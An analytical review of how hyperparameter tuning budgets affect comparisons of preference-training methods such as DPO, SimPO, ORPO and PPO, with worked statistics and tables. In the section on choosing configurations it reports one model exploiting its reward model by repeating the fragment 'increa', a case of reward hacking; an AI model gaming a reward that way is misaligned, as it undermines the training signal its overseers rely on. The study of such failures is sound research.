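| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
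| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

To compare loss functions, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 of its variants, using five seeds for each. None beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes scores by about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size, and advises practitioners to use plain DPO.

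Li describes this as both a shared-settings and a default-settings comparison. The design fixes the model family, the data, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule and varies only the loss. But Li also writes that each of the 20 losses ran with its published default hyperparameters, because practitioners would use it that way.

The settings that Li lists fit the first description better. Every algorithm has a learning rate of 1e-6, and DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO all have a beta of 0.1. SimPO's margin of 0.5 follows its authors' advice, but they recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5, which is at least 20 times larger. The list covers only the eight main algorithms, so the 19 variants could have run with other values. But SimPO scored 38.7 in the main comparison and 38.2 among the variants, which suggests that both comparisons used the same settings.

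### What a beta of 0.1 does to SimPO

The effect of such a low beta is visible in the gradient of SimPO's loss, which Meng and colleagues derive in an appendix. Each preference pair changes the model in proportion to a weight

$$s=\sigma(\gamma-\beta D),$$

where $D$ is the average log probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. If the model already finds the preferred answer much more probable, $D$ is large and the pair should need little further training. These are the weights under the settings that Li lists and under typical settings from SimPO's authors:

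| $D$ | Weight at beta 0.1, gamma 0.5 | Weight at beta 2, gamma 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

With a beta of 2, training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong and gives little weight to those it has learned, while a beta of 0.1 weights all pairs almost equally. With the lower beta, the weight reaches 0.5, where the reward gap equals the margin, only at $D=5$. The tokens of the preferred answer are then on average about 150 times as probable as those of the rejected one. With a beta of 2 and a margin of 1, the weight reaches 0.5 when they are 1.6 times as probable.

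Training at the low beta therefore keeps pushing apart answers that are already well separated. This may do harm, because two answers to the same maths problem share many words. Xiao and colleagues argue that when DPO or SimPO makes the rejected answer less probable, the preferred one often becomes less probable too, and that this hurts performance on maths and coding.

Beta also multiplies the whole gradient, but this does little to slow training when beta is small. The optimizer in these runs, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor mostly cancels.

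DPO behaves differently at the same beta because it sums the log ratios over all tokens. If two answers have 150 tokens each and their log ratios differ by 0.1 per token, the total difference is 15. A beta of 0.1 turns this into 1.5, which lowers the pair's weight from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.18. Giving both losses a beta of 0.1 therefore does not treat them equally, because DPO's weights fall early in training and SimPO's hardly fall at all.

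This may be why SimPO did so badly on the small models, but nobody has shown that it is. The best evidence against it is that SimPO came first at 7B with the same listed settings. But its lead over DPO there is only 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and DPO is 4 points ahead under the lenient rule. The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Still, the 7B model clearly improved with a beta of 0.1, so that value doesn't always make SimPO fail.

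SimPO itself may also be bad for maths. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B Base with their own settings, its GSM8K score fell from 46.3 to 31.5 with SimPO, but only to 38.7 with DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both methods lowered the score by about 18 points. Meng and colleagues used general chat data, so the comparison with Li's models is loose, but a sensible beta evidently doesn't prevent a drop in maths performance.

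A few more runs would probably settle the matter. One SimPO run on the 1.5B model took 14 minutes on one GPU, so a dozen configurations would take less than 3 GPU-hours, plus evaluation. Li decided against tuning each variant because there would be too many combinations. But training 12 configurations for each of the 20 losses would take between 56 and 108 GPU-hours, less than half of what the study used.

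### No significant winner is not the same as no difference

Li compared each variant with DPO using a t-test and divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, 19, to get 0.26%. This correction guards against declaring a winner by chance but makes real differences harder to detect. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1 point or more.

The reported numbers don't support this. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points across seeds. If a variant's scores vary as much, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of

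$$2.3\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}\approx 1.45\text{ points.}$$

At the corrected threshold, the observed gap has to be about 4.3 times this, or a little over 6 points, to count as significant. For an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true gap must be nearly 8 points. If the true gap were 1 point, the test would detect it less than 1% of the time.

Gaps of 8 points are rare among preference losses. Even the leads over DPO in the SimPO paper, on a different benchmark, were smaller. In Li's experiment, ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO and a variant called DPOP averaged 3.9 more, but neither gap was significant after the correction. ORPO's p-value was 0.013. If all 19 variants were equal to DPO and the tests were independent, the lowest p-value would be 0.013 or less about 23% of the time. So we can't tell from these data whether ORPO is better than DPO.

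Li argues that tuning probably would not change the conclusion, and points out that even the top-ranked variant's advantage, which was more than two standard deviations, was not statistically significant. But an advantage that large is a reason to run more seeds and poor evidence that the losses are equivalent.

Li found that the framework had not passed the seed to the code that orders the training data, so most runs with different seeds were identical. The paper reports this and includes reruns with the fault corrected. But for 12 of the 20 losses in the variant experiment, the final training loss was the same to the last digit across all five seeds, while the test scores varied across seeds for all 20. The evaluation involved no random sampling, so identical training should have led to identical answers. It is unclear what the variation in test scores measures for those 12 losses, and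 the p-values have the same problem.

The corrected reruns at 1.5B are fewer but easier to interpret. All three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, by 3.2 points on average. This gap, which appears even without tuning IPO, is hard to reconcile with the claim that the loss function makes a difference of about 1 point.

A narrower claim still holds and could help practitioners. Someone with a 1.5B model and maths data who replaces DPO with another loss function, without tuning it, shouldn't expect a large improvement and may get much worse results. Comparing methods at their default settings is the right way to establish this kind of claim, provided the defaults are the published ones.

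### What an equal budget counts

If researchers give every method the same tuning budget, they don't have to choose a single hyperparameter setting or trust the published values. But they can count a budget in trials, GPU-hours, trials per hyperparameter or hours of human work, and two searches that are equal in one unit are usually unequal in the others.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, provide a good case for counting, because they describe their search in detail. They tuned DPO and SimPO on four models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, in two stages. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate at 6e-7 and tried seven values of beta. They then took the two best and tried each with four other learning rates, so the search had 7 + 8 = 15 trials. For SimPO, the first stage covered two betas and six margins, and the total was 12 + 8 = 20. (These counts follow the paper's appendix.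 The main text mentions only one best setting going into the second stage, which would make it 11 and 16.)

SimPO had more trials, but that doesn't settle which method got the larger search:

| Unit | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 15 | 20 |
| Trials per hyperparameter | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Share of the full grid | 43% | 33% |
| GPU time at Li's speeds for a 1.5B model | 5.0 hours | 4.7 hours |
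| GPU time at Li's speeds for a 7B model | 90 hours | 110 hours |

The last two rows combine Pan and colleagues' trial counts with the training times Li measured, so they are only illustrations. SimPO doesn't need a reference model and trains faster, which makes up for its five extra trials at 1.5B but not at 7B.

The choice of unit matters far more when researchers compare preference losses with reinforcement learning. In Li's experiments on the 1.5B model, one run of a GRPO variant took 2.8 GPU-hours and one DPO run took a third of a GPU-hour. If both methods get 12 trials, the GRPO search uses about eight times as much GPU time. If they instead each get the GPU time of 12 DPO trials, GRPO can complete only one trial, which leaves no room to tune its settings.

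The right unit depends on the purpose of equal treatment. Giving each method the same number of trials limits the advantage of picking the best of many scores, however many GPU-hours each trial takes. Equal GPU-hours are better for advising a user who has to pay for the search. I want papers to report both, since one can't be worked out from the other.

Pre-DPO shows that a comparison can serve one of these purposes without serving another. It first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then starts again from the original model and runs DPO with the newly trained model as the reference. Pan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score. They apparently used the same kind of search for this second run, so the methods have about the same chance of a lucky best result. However, a user who wants the reported result also has to tune the first model,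 for a total of 30 trials, compared with 15 for DPO alone.

Pan and colleagues trained DPO for two epochs to match the computation of Pre-DPO's two runs. DPO still scored lower, with 11.0 against 12.5 on one Llama model and 35.2 against 39.3 on another. This comparison equalizes the training computation but not the hyperparameter search. The paper lists no separately tuned settings for the two-epoch runs, and the best beta and learning rate for one epoch may not be the best for two.

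The search ranges also matter, whatever the number of trials. For the two models that started from a base model, DPO's best beta was 0.005, the lowest value Pan and colleagues tried. SimPO beat DPO on those same two models, by 2.6 and 9.9 points. Pan and colleagues suggest that SimPO did better there because the preferred and rejected answers differed more in length, which suits a loss that averages over tokens. DPO may also have needed a still lower beta, as it did in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments. SimPO's best beta was 2.5 in all four cases, also at the edge of its search range, so SimPO may have had room to improve too.

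Human effort is the hardest resource to count, and it may be the most important. Suppose a researcher reads the answers from a bad run, notices that the prompts were in the wrong format, and corrects the format. This could raise the score more than another 20 trials would, but it appears in a record of the search as just one more trial. Giving each method the same number of trials therefore doesn't correct for the extra work of this kind that authors put into their own method.

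### Methods with more hyperparameters

Giving every method the same total number of trials is safer than allotting trials per hyperparameter, which rewards methods for having more hyperparameters. If researchers were tuning two hyperparameters for DPO and added a third that had no effect on training, the per-hyperparameter rule would give DPO 50% more trials. Its best score would rise on average, although the method was the same. With random search and a fixed total, the useless hyperparameter would make no difference. A loss with three hyperparameters is harder to tune than a loss with two, and under equal totals, any difficulty in setting the extra one affects the method's score, as it would affect a user's results.

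The problem is sharper when one method contains the other as a special case. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, studied this for optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes of the weights. Momentum, an older optimizer, moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times a running average $m$ of the gradients. Adam also divides by the recent size of the gradients, $\sqrt{v}$, plus a small constant $\epsilon$:

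$$\text{momentum: } \eta\, m \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } \frac{\eta\, m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, the denominator in Adam's update is nearly constant, and Adam behaves like momentum with a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$. With enough tuning, Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum. Several earlier studies found that it did, but Choi and colleagues showed that such rankings can reverse when the search space changes. In their own experiments, they also tuned settings that people usually leave alone, such as $\epsilon$, and the more general optimizer never did worse.

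One preference loss can also contain another as a special case. R-DPO with a length penalty of zero is DPO, yet R-DPO scored lower than DPO on Llama-3 Base in the SimPO experiments. This was possible because Meng and colleagues only searched penalties from 0.05 to 1.0. If they had included zero, R-DPO's search would have contained every DPO configuration, and its best configuration could have scored lower only because of noise or because the metric used to choose configurations differed from the one reported.

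When one method is a special case of another, the more general method can at worst tie if both are tuned to their best settings, so the comparison shows only the size of the gain. With a limited tuning budget, either method can win, because the general method has to spread its trials over more settings.

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2020) treat the distribution from which a search draws hyperparameter values as part of the optimizer. For each optimizer, they run a random search with that distribution and report the tuning curve. An optimizer can enter in several versions, such as Adam with all its settings tuned and Adam with only the learning rate tuned. An extra setting then makes a method harder to tune in the benchmark by exactly as much as it would for a user who searches the same way. Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues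 conclude that Adam is the most practical choice, especially when the budget is small.

For the invented losses A and B, this procedure would show A slightly ahead after one trial and B after two, and readers could pick the loss that suits the number of trials they can run. To apply it to real preference losses, authors would have to publish a distribution for each hyperparameter, for instance a beta between 1 and 10. They could still narrow the distribution after a long private search. But other people would then run the method with the narrow distribution on new models, and the scores would drop if that distribution suited only the authors' setup.

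### Methods that claim to need no tuning

SimPER makes a low tuning cost its main selling point. Xiao and colleagues define its loss on one pair as

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPER}}=-e^{a(y_w)}+e^{a(y_l)},$$

where $a$ is again the average log probability per token. There is no beta or margin to set. In a sense, though, the authors have set them already. One could put a beta into the exponents, and SimPER is the version in which it equals 1. Anybody could turn SimPO into a loss without hyperparameters in the same way, by fixing beta at 2.5 and the margin at 1. The interesting claim is that SimPER's fixed choice works across models where SimPO's would not.

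The SimPER results appear to be strong evidence for this. Xiao and colleagues searched only four learning rates for SimPER, while the ranges they list for SimPO allow 48 configurations. Even so, SimPER beat SimPO on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score in all four setups, by 0.9 to 5.7 points. By the rule of Dodge and colleagues, extra search can't explain this lead.

However, the comparison was probably not run side by side. Xiao and colleagues write that they thoroughly tuned every baseline, but on both Mistral models their AlpacaEval 2 scores for all six baselines match those in the SimPO paper to the last decimal. Independent training runs would almost never agree that closely, so these scores were very likely copied. If so, different teams ran the searches on different hardware, and we can't know what the baselines would have scored in Xiao and colleagues' own setup.

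Searching over four learning rates is also a form of tuning. A direct test of the claim that a method needs no tuning would fix one configuration, including the learning rate, and use it on many models that played no part in choosing it. Competing methods should also run with fixed defaults. If SimPER won this comparison, the claim would hold for users who never tune. The test would not show how SimPER compares with a well-tuned SimPO, which matters more to a user with a budget for 50 trials.

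### AI agents against human researchers

Budgets become very unequal when a comparison includes an AI agent that can run experiments around the clock. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested whether agents can improve a model's behaviour on ten known problems, such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve results on publicly available safety benchmarks. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

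The agents clearly outperformed the human researchers. Anthropic measured the share of the safety headroom each method closed, where headroom is the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A method that raises a model's score from 60% to 90%, for example, closes 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75%. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%.

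But the agents reached their figure through iterative testing, while the humans' methods were one-shot. An agent that trains a model, looks at its score and tries again is searching, and its best method is picked from many attempts. The comparison may still be fair for deciding whether a lab should hand this kind of work to agents, since running many trials cheaply is a large part of what makes agents useful. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents have better ideas than people. To test that, one could give the human researchers as many training runs as the agents had, or judge the agents by their first proposal.

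The improvements seem to be real rather than luck on the benchmarks, because the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in multi-turn audits of the model's behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, these checks don't correct for the inequality between the two searches.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also reports runs in which the agents started from the human researchers' ideas. Comparing these with runs without the ideas is closer to a matched comparison, because agents did the testing in both cases, which removes most of the difference in search. The runs with human ideas did no better, which fits the view that much of the 65-point gap on deception came from the repeated testing.

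## What happened to rankings of alignment methods after retuning

Several groups have run a separate hyperparameter search for each of several existing alignment methods and ranked the methods again. Differences between similar losses mostly shrank to a point or two, while some differences between families of methods remained. The results still conflict on whether PPO beats DPO.

### Eight preference losses, each with its own search

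In their main experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) using UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 chat dialogues. They then trained each model on UltraFeedback with eight losses: DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and the less common NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and ASFT.

ORPO and ASFT did not fit this design because both normally train a base model in a single stage, with an SFT term in the loss. In a preliminary experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues removed that term and ran a separate SFT stage first. ORPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 14.8 to 24.1, slightly above DPO's 23.4, and ASFT's rose from 14.5 to 16.4. They tried up to 24 configurations of the one-stage versions and only 3 of the two-stage versions, so a larger search can't explain the improvement. When they ran the SFT stage but kept the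 SFT term in the loss, ORPO scored only 13.4. That low score may help explain why ORPO trailed DPO by 12 points in the SimPO experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already been through SFT.

They also gave both losses a beta. ORPO scores an answer by its log odds, $o(y)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The new version of the loss on one pair is

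$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[o(y_w)-o(y_l)]\big),$$

and a beta of 1 gives back the old preference term. On Llama 3.1 8B, tuning beta added 8.3 points to ASFT's AlpacaEval 2 score and 3.5 to ORPO's, compared with the best learning rate at a beta of 1. For summaries of Reddit posts by the 3B model, it added 43.4 points to ASFT's win rate and 7.0 to ORPO's.

These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after tuning. The number of configurations follows from the values that the paper lists for the 8B model:

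| Loss | Configurations, 8B | Best score, 8B | Mean of top three, 8B | Best score, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO with beta | 24 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 10.67 |
| IPO | 18 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 11.24 |
| SimPO | 7 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 10.56 |
| DPO | 18 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 11.43 |
| NCA | 36 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 10.33 |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 10.62 |
| APO-Zero | 28 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 10.36 |
| ASFT with beta | 24 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 10.63 |

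Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, all methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. On the 8B model, three losses score higher than DPO, but by at most 1.4 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 from the choice of questions, so even the largest lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

SimPO's published lead over DPO shrank the most. In the SimPO paper, SimPO led by 3.8 points with the same datasets and an 8B Llama-3 base model. Here it leads by 0.8 points at 8B and trails by 0.9 at 3B. The most likely reason is that DPO's best beta here was lower than any tested in the SimPO paper, though the model versions and other training details also differ. At 8B, SimPO also had the smallest search of any method, covering seven betas at one learning rate taken from the earlier work, so a full search might have improved its score.

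The best scores are somewhat too high because Gorbatovski and colleagues chose configurations by the same AlpacaEval 2 score that they report. Averaging each method's top three configurations reduces the effect of luck and drops ORPO from first place to fourth.

ORPO's drop shows how much a result can depend on one run. Its best configuration scored 28.25, and with beta fixed at 1 it would have scored 24.79. Since its top three configurations averaged 25.67, the run with a beta of 1 must have been the second best in the grid. The entire 3.5-point gain from tuning ORPO's beta at 8B therefore comes from a single configuration. The gain probably wasn't pure luck, since the same model also came first on MT-Bench with a different judge, but repeating the run with a few other seeds would have been an easy check. ASFT's gain is much more reliable, because its top three configurations all scored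 far above the 12.6 it reached with a beta of 1.

### The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses

One difference at 8B is too large to attribute to noise. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all beat NCA, Cal-DPO, ASFT and APO-Zero, by 5.1 points on average. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the first four losses pairwise because they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, which means they push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down in separate terms.

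The size of the searches can't explain this gap, because every pairwise loss had at most 24 configurations and every pointwise loss had at least 24. The gap also doesn't depend on one lucky configuration per method, since the lowest top-three mean among the pairwise losses (25.67) is well above the highest among the pointwise losses (22.75).

The choice of benchmark is a more serious worry, but the pairwise losses also outscored the pointwise ones on other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise losses scored 19.0 to 21.5 and the pointwise ones 13.5 to 17.3. GPT-4 models judge both benchmarks, so Gorbatovski and colleagues also ran MT-Bench with Kimi K2.5 as judge. There the pairwise losses scored 5.22 to 5.52 and the pointwise ones 4.96 to 5.16.

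The researchers tested the split with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and the actual division gave the largest difference in favour of the first group on each of the four metrics at 8B. The p-value is therefore 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can give. This would be weaker evidence if they had noticed the grouping only after seeing the scores, so results on other models matter more.

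Results on the other models were mostly similar. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On Qwen 2.5 14B, trained and tested on maths problems that need no judge, the pairwise losses averaged 31.5% to 32.8% across six tests and the pointwise ones 30.8% to 31.0%. The split was much weaker on the smaller models. The two groups overlapped on Qwen 2.5 7B, and on Llama 3.2 3B they differed by only half a point on AlpacaEval 2. They also hardly differed on Reddit summaries, where seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, which left little room for any method to stand out.

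The main weakness of the 8B result is that the range of learning rates may have been too narrow. Three of the four pointwise losses did best at 3e-7, the lowest rate tried, so they might have improved at an even lower one. DPO and IPO did best at 1e-6, the highest rate tried, and might have improved at a higher one. On Mistral 7B, all four pairwise losses did best at the lowest rate and still beat the pointwise losses, so the limited range probably doesn't explain the gap between the two groups.

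Gorbatovski and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. Suppose a model gives high scores to every answer to one prompt and low scores to every answer to another. Adding a constant to both answers' scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, just as $Z(x)$ cancels in DPO. It does change a pointwise loss, so training also shifts the scores for whole prompts up or down, which uses capacity that could have gone into ranking the answers. A very small model can't do either well and a very capable one can do both, so the gap would be largest for models in between.

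The researchers tested this mechanism with tiny networks trained on artificial data, averaging over 1,000 seeds. Without a built-in bias between prompts, all the losses ranked answers equally well. With the bias, the pairwise losses did better in networks of about three hidden units, but the difference disappeared in networks with more than four. This supports the mechanism, but the researchers designed the data to contain it. It is less certain that the same mechanism causes the gap in 8B language models.

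In the maths experiments, SimPO's best beta was 20 on both Qwen models, the highest value tried and 200 times the beta that Li used for SimPO on maths in the oxRL study. Even after tuning, SimPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K with the 7B model, against 83.0% for DPO. SimPO's listed search space was much larger than DPO's, so extra search doesn't explain DPO's lead. Better settings probably fix only part of SimPO's weakness in maths.

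The ranking also depends on the model that preference training starts from. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the 8B comparison with SFT on only part of UltraChat. After SFT on 3% of the data, ASFT, which comes last in the table, beat all the other pointwise losses, plus ORPO and SimPO. These runs reused the settings that had worked best after full SFT, so it's unclear whether the ranking changed because of the losses themselves or because the old settings don't suit a weaker starting model.

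### Seventeen algorithms on one grid

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered many more methods with a coarser search. It compares seventeen algorithms according to the abstract, though the table of win rates has eighteen rows. All of them start from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The tasks are summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answering helpfully and harmlessly (H/H). A second version of TL;DR replaces the learned reward model with a rule based on word overlap and length.

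Spangher and colleagues tried three values for each of three hyperparameters per algorithm. Every algorithm used the same set of learning rates (1e-7, 1e-6 and 1e-5) and KL penalty weights (0.05, 0.1 and 0.3), while the third hyperparameter was specific to the algorithm. They discussed these choices at length with the methods' authors, which is good protection against running a baseline badly.

They then measured how often each tuned model's answers beat those of the SFT model, with a 7B model as judge. These are some of the results:

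| Algorithm | TL;DR (%) | H/H (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| DRO | 61 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

REINFORCE is an old and simple reinforcement learning algorithm that makes answers more probable in proportion to their reward. The version with a baseline first subtracts the expected reward for the prompt. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several of its own answers. DRO, like KTO, learns from single answers instead of pairs.

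The abstract lists IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N as consistently top-performing, but IPO and best-of-N are top performers only on summaries. On H/H, IPO does about as well as the SFT model it started from, and best-of-N matches PPO.

Small differences in this table are weak evidence that one algorithm is better than another. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors of two algorithms are independent, the true gap between them must be about 14 points for a test to detect it 80% of the time.

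Spangher and colleagues also estimate that the judge is right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were equally likely in both directions, a true win rate $t$ would appear as

$$0.7t+0.3(1-t)=0.3+0.4t.$$

All gaps would then shrink to 40% of their true size, and no algorithm could score much above 70%. GRPO's 75% is slightly higher, so this model is only rough. The judge may also have consistent biases, such as a preference for a certain style, that some algorithms train models to satisfy. This possibility is more worrying, and adding more prompts would not fix it.

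The reported search also leaves questions open. Across 16 of the algorithms and three settings, the best learning rate was 1e-7 in 33 of 48 cases. That is the lowest rate in the stated sweep, so the effect of going lower is unknown. The best rate was never 1e-5, so a third of the grid contained no best configurations. In nine cases, the table lists a best rate of 5e-7, which the stated sweep doesn't contain. Three values for each of three hyperparameters make 27 configurations, so 18 algorithms in three settings need 1,458 runs, but Spangher and colleagues report over 3,500. They may have run extra values or repeats, but a reader can't tell which algorithms received them.

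Some of the values are also hard to interpret. The grid for DPO includes a "beta" of 0, which was the best value on TL;DR. In the usual DPO loss, a beta of 0 makes the loss constant and the model learns nothing, so "beta" must refer to a different setting here. If the KL weight is what DPO usually calls beta, the search never went below 0.05. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, 0.05 was the best beta for Reddit summaries, but the best values for general chat were much lower.

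Spangher and colleagues used a better method for choosing configurations than many papers. They filtered runs by training reward and a word-overlap score before comparing win rates, so the win rates depend less on lucky selection. However, a model can also get a high reward by exploiting the reward model. One of their models answered a request for a summary by repeating the fragment "increa" over and over.

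### How PPO came to beat DPO

Papers on preference losses often left PPO out or reported weak results for it. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the weak results came from PPO itself or from how people ran it, and found three changes that improved its performance.

One change is advantage normalization. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will get. The advantage is the difference between the reward the answer got and the reward the critic predicted. Normalization subtracts the average advantage in the batch and divides by the standard deviation, so the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Another change is a larger batch, up from 64 answers to a default of 512, which averages out more of the noise.

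Finally, Xu and colleagues updated the reference model as a moving average of the policy's weights instead of keeping it fixed as the SFT model. The KL penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it ends up from where it started.

They added the changes one at a time. HH-RLHF is the preference dataset behind the H/H task, and its column shows the average score from a reward model not used in training. APPS is a set of programming problems at three difficulty levels, and its columns show the share of problems for which at least one of five programs passed all tests. The dialogue model is Llama 2 7B, and the programming model is Code Llama 34B.

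| Method | HH-RLHF (reward) | APPS introductory (%) | APPS interview (%) | APPS competition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, small batch | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| with advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| and large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| and moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

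On programming, the three changes reverse the ranking. Plain PPO solved about half as many introductory problems as iterative DPO, in which the model generates new answers between rounds of training and learns from them. With all three changes, PPO was 10 points ahead. Xu and colleagues say the large batch helped most, but in their APPS results, advantage normalization accounts for the largest share of the gain at every difficulty level. That share might have been different if they had added the changes in another order.

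On dialogue, the changes hardly mattered. Plain PPO already scored 0.706, against 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.611 for ordinary DPO.

Xu and colleagues tuned DPO much less than PPO. They ran DPO with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-6, and tuned only the batch size. In a separate check on HH-RLHF, betas of 0.05 and 0.2 gave 0.609 and 0.597, so a small change of beta wouldn't have helped. But they report no other learning rate, and no beta near the 0.003 to 0.01 that worked best for chat in later searches. For PPO, they also kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data.

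On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. The DPO model had begun to write meaningless code, which shows that this training run failed, but more tuning might have rescued it. By contrast, when plain PPO fell far below the SFT model on APPS, the researchers looked for the cause and fixed it.

Xu and colleagues made DPO safer by changing its starting model and training data. On a safety dataset, DPO's share of safe answers was 55.4% when it started from a general SFT model. It rose to 71.8% after extra SFT on safe answers, to 80.8% after they removed pairs in which both answers were unsafe, and to 95.8% after they removed pairs in which both were safe. PPO reached 99.5% without any of these changes. The last filter also made DPO's answers less helpful.

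PPO and DPO were closer in direct comparisons than in reward scores. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties, a difference that could be due to chance. Human raters also preferred PPO, by 45% to 29%.

### A smaller lead for PPO on shared data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2, an open 13B chat model, with each method on five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO. They then averaged scores on eleven benchmarks within six categories.

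| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. If the two methods were equally good, PPO would lead on all five about 3% of the time. The lead is far smaller than the effect of changing the dataset, since DPO's scores in this table range from 54.7 to 61.0.

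The difference between PPO and DPO also varied by category, which the averages don't show. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 higher on safety, but nearly all of that gain comes from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, the safety scores differed by less than a point. Based on these results, someone who cares mostly about truthful answers could reasonably prefer DPO.

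Ivison and colleagues report that tuning PPO's KL coefficient was important. They also found that replacing a 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback with a 70B one raised PPO's GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%, but raised the average over all benchmarks only from 62.2 to 62.8. PPO's score therefore depends on the quality of its reward model, which DPO doesn't have, and it is debatable whether using a better reward model counts as tuning PPO or as giving it extra resources.

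### Why a later search still ranked PPO lower

Spangher and colleagues published after both of these papers and still found PPO about 10 points behind DPO on each task. Their PPO search covered 27 configurations of the learning rate, the KL weight and the sampling temperature used to generate training answers. They don't list batch size, advantage normalization or a moving reference model among the settings they searched. Their PPO may have had some of these built in, but the search didn't test them, so it could have missed the settings that matter most.

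The temperature values were probably a poor use of the budget. Two of the three, 1.5 and 2.0, make a model's output much more random than usual, whereas Xu and colleagues sampled at 1.0. Yet PPO did best at 2.0 on both versions of TL;DR, which may mean something else in the setup was wrong, such as too little variety in the answers at normal temperatures.

However, the missing changes can't explain the whole conflict. The two groups got opposite results on the HH-RLHF data, where Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead of DPO even without the three changes.

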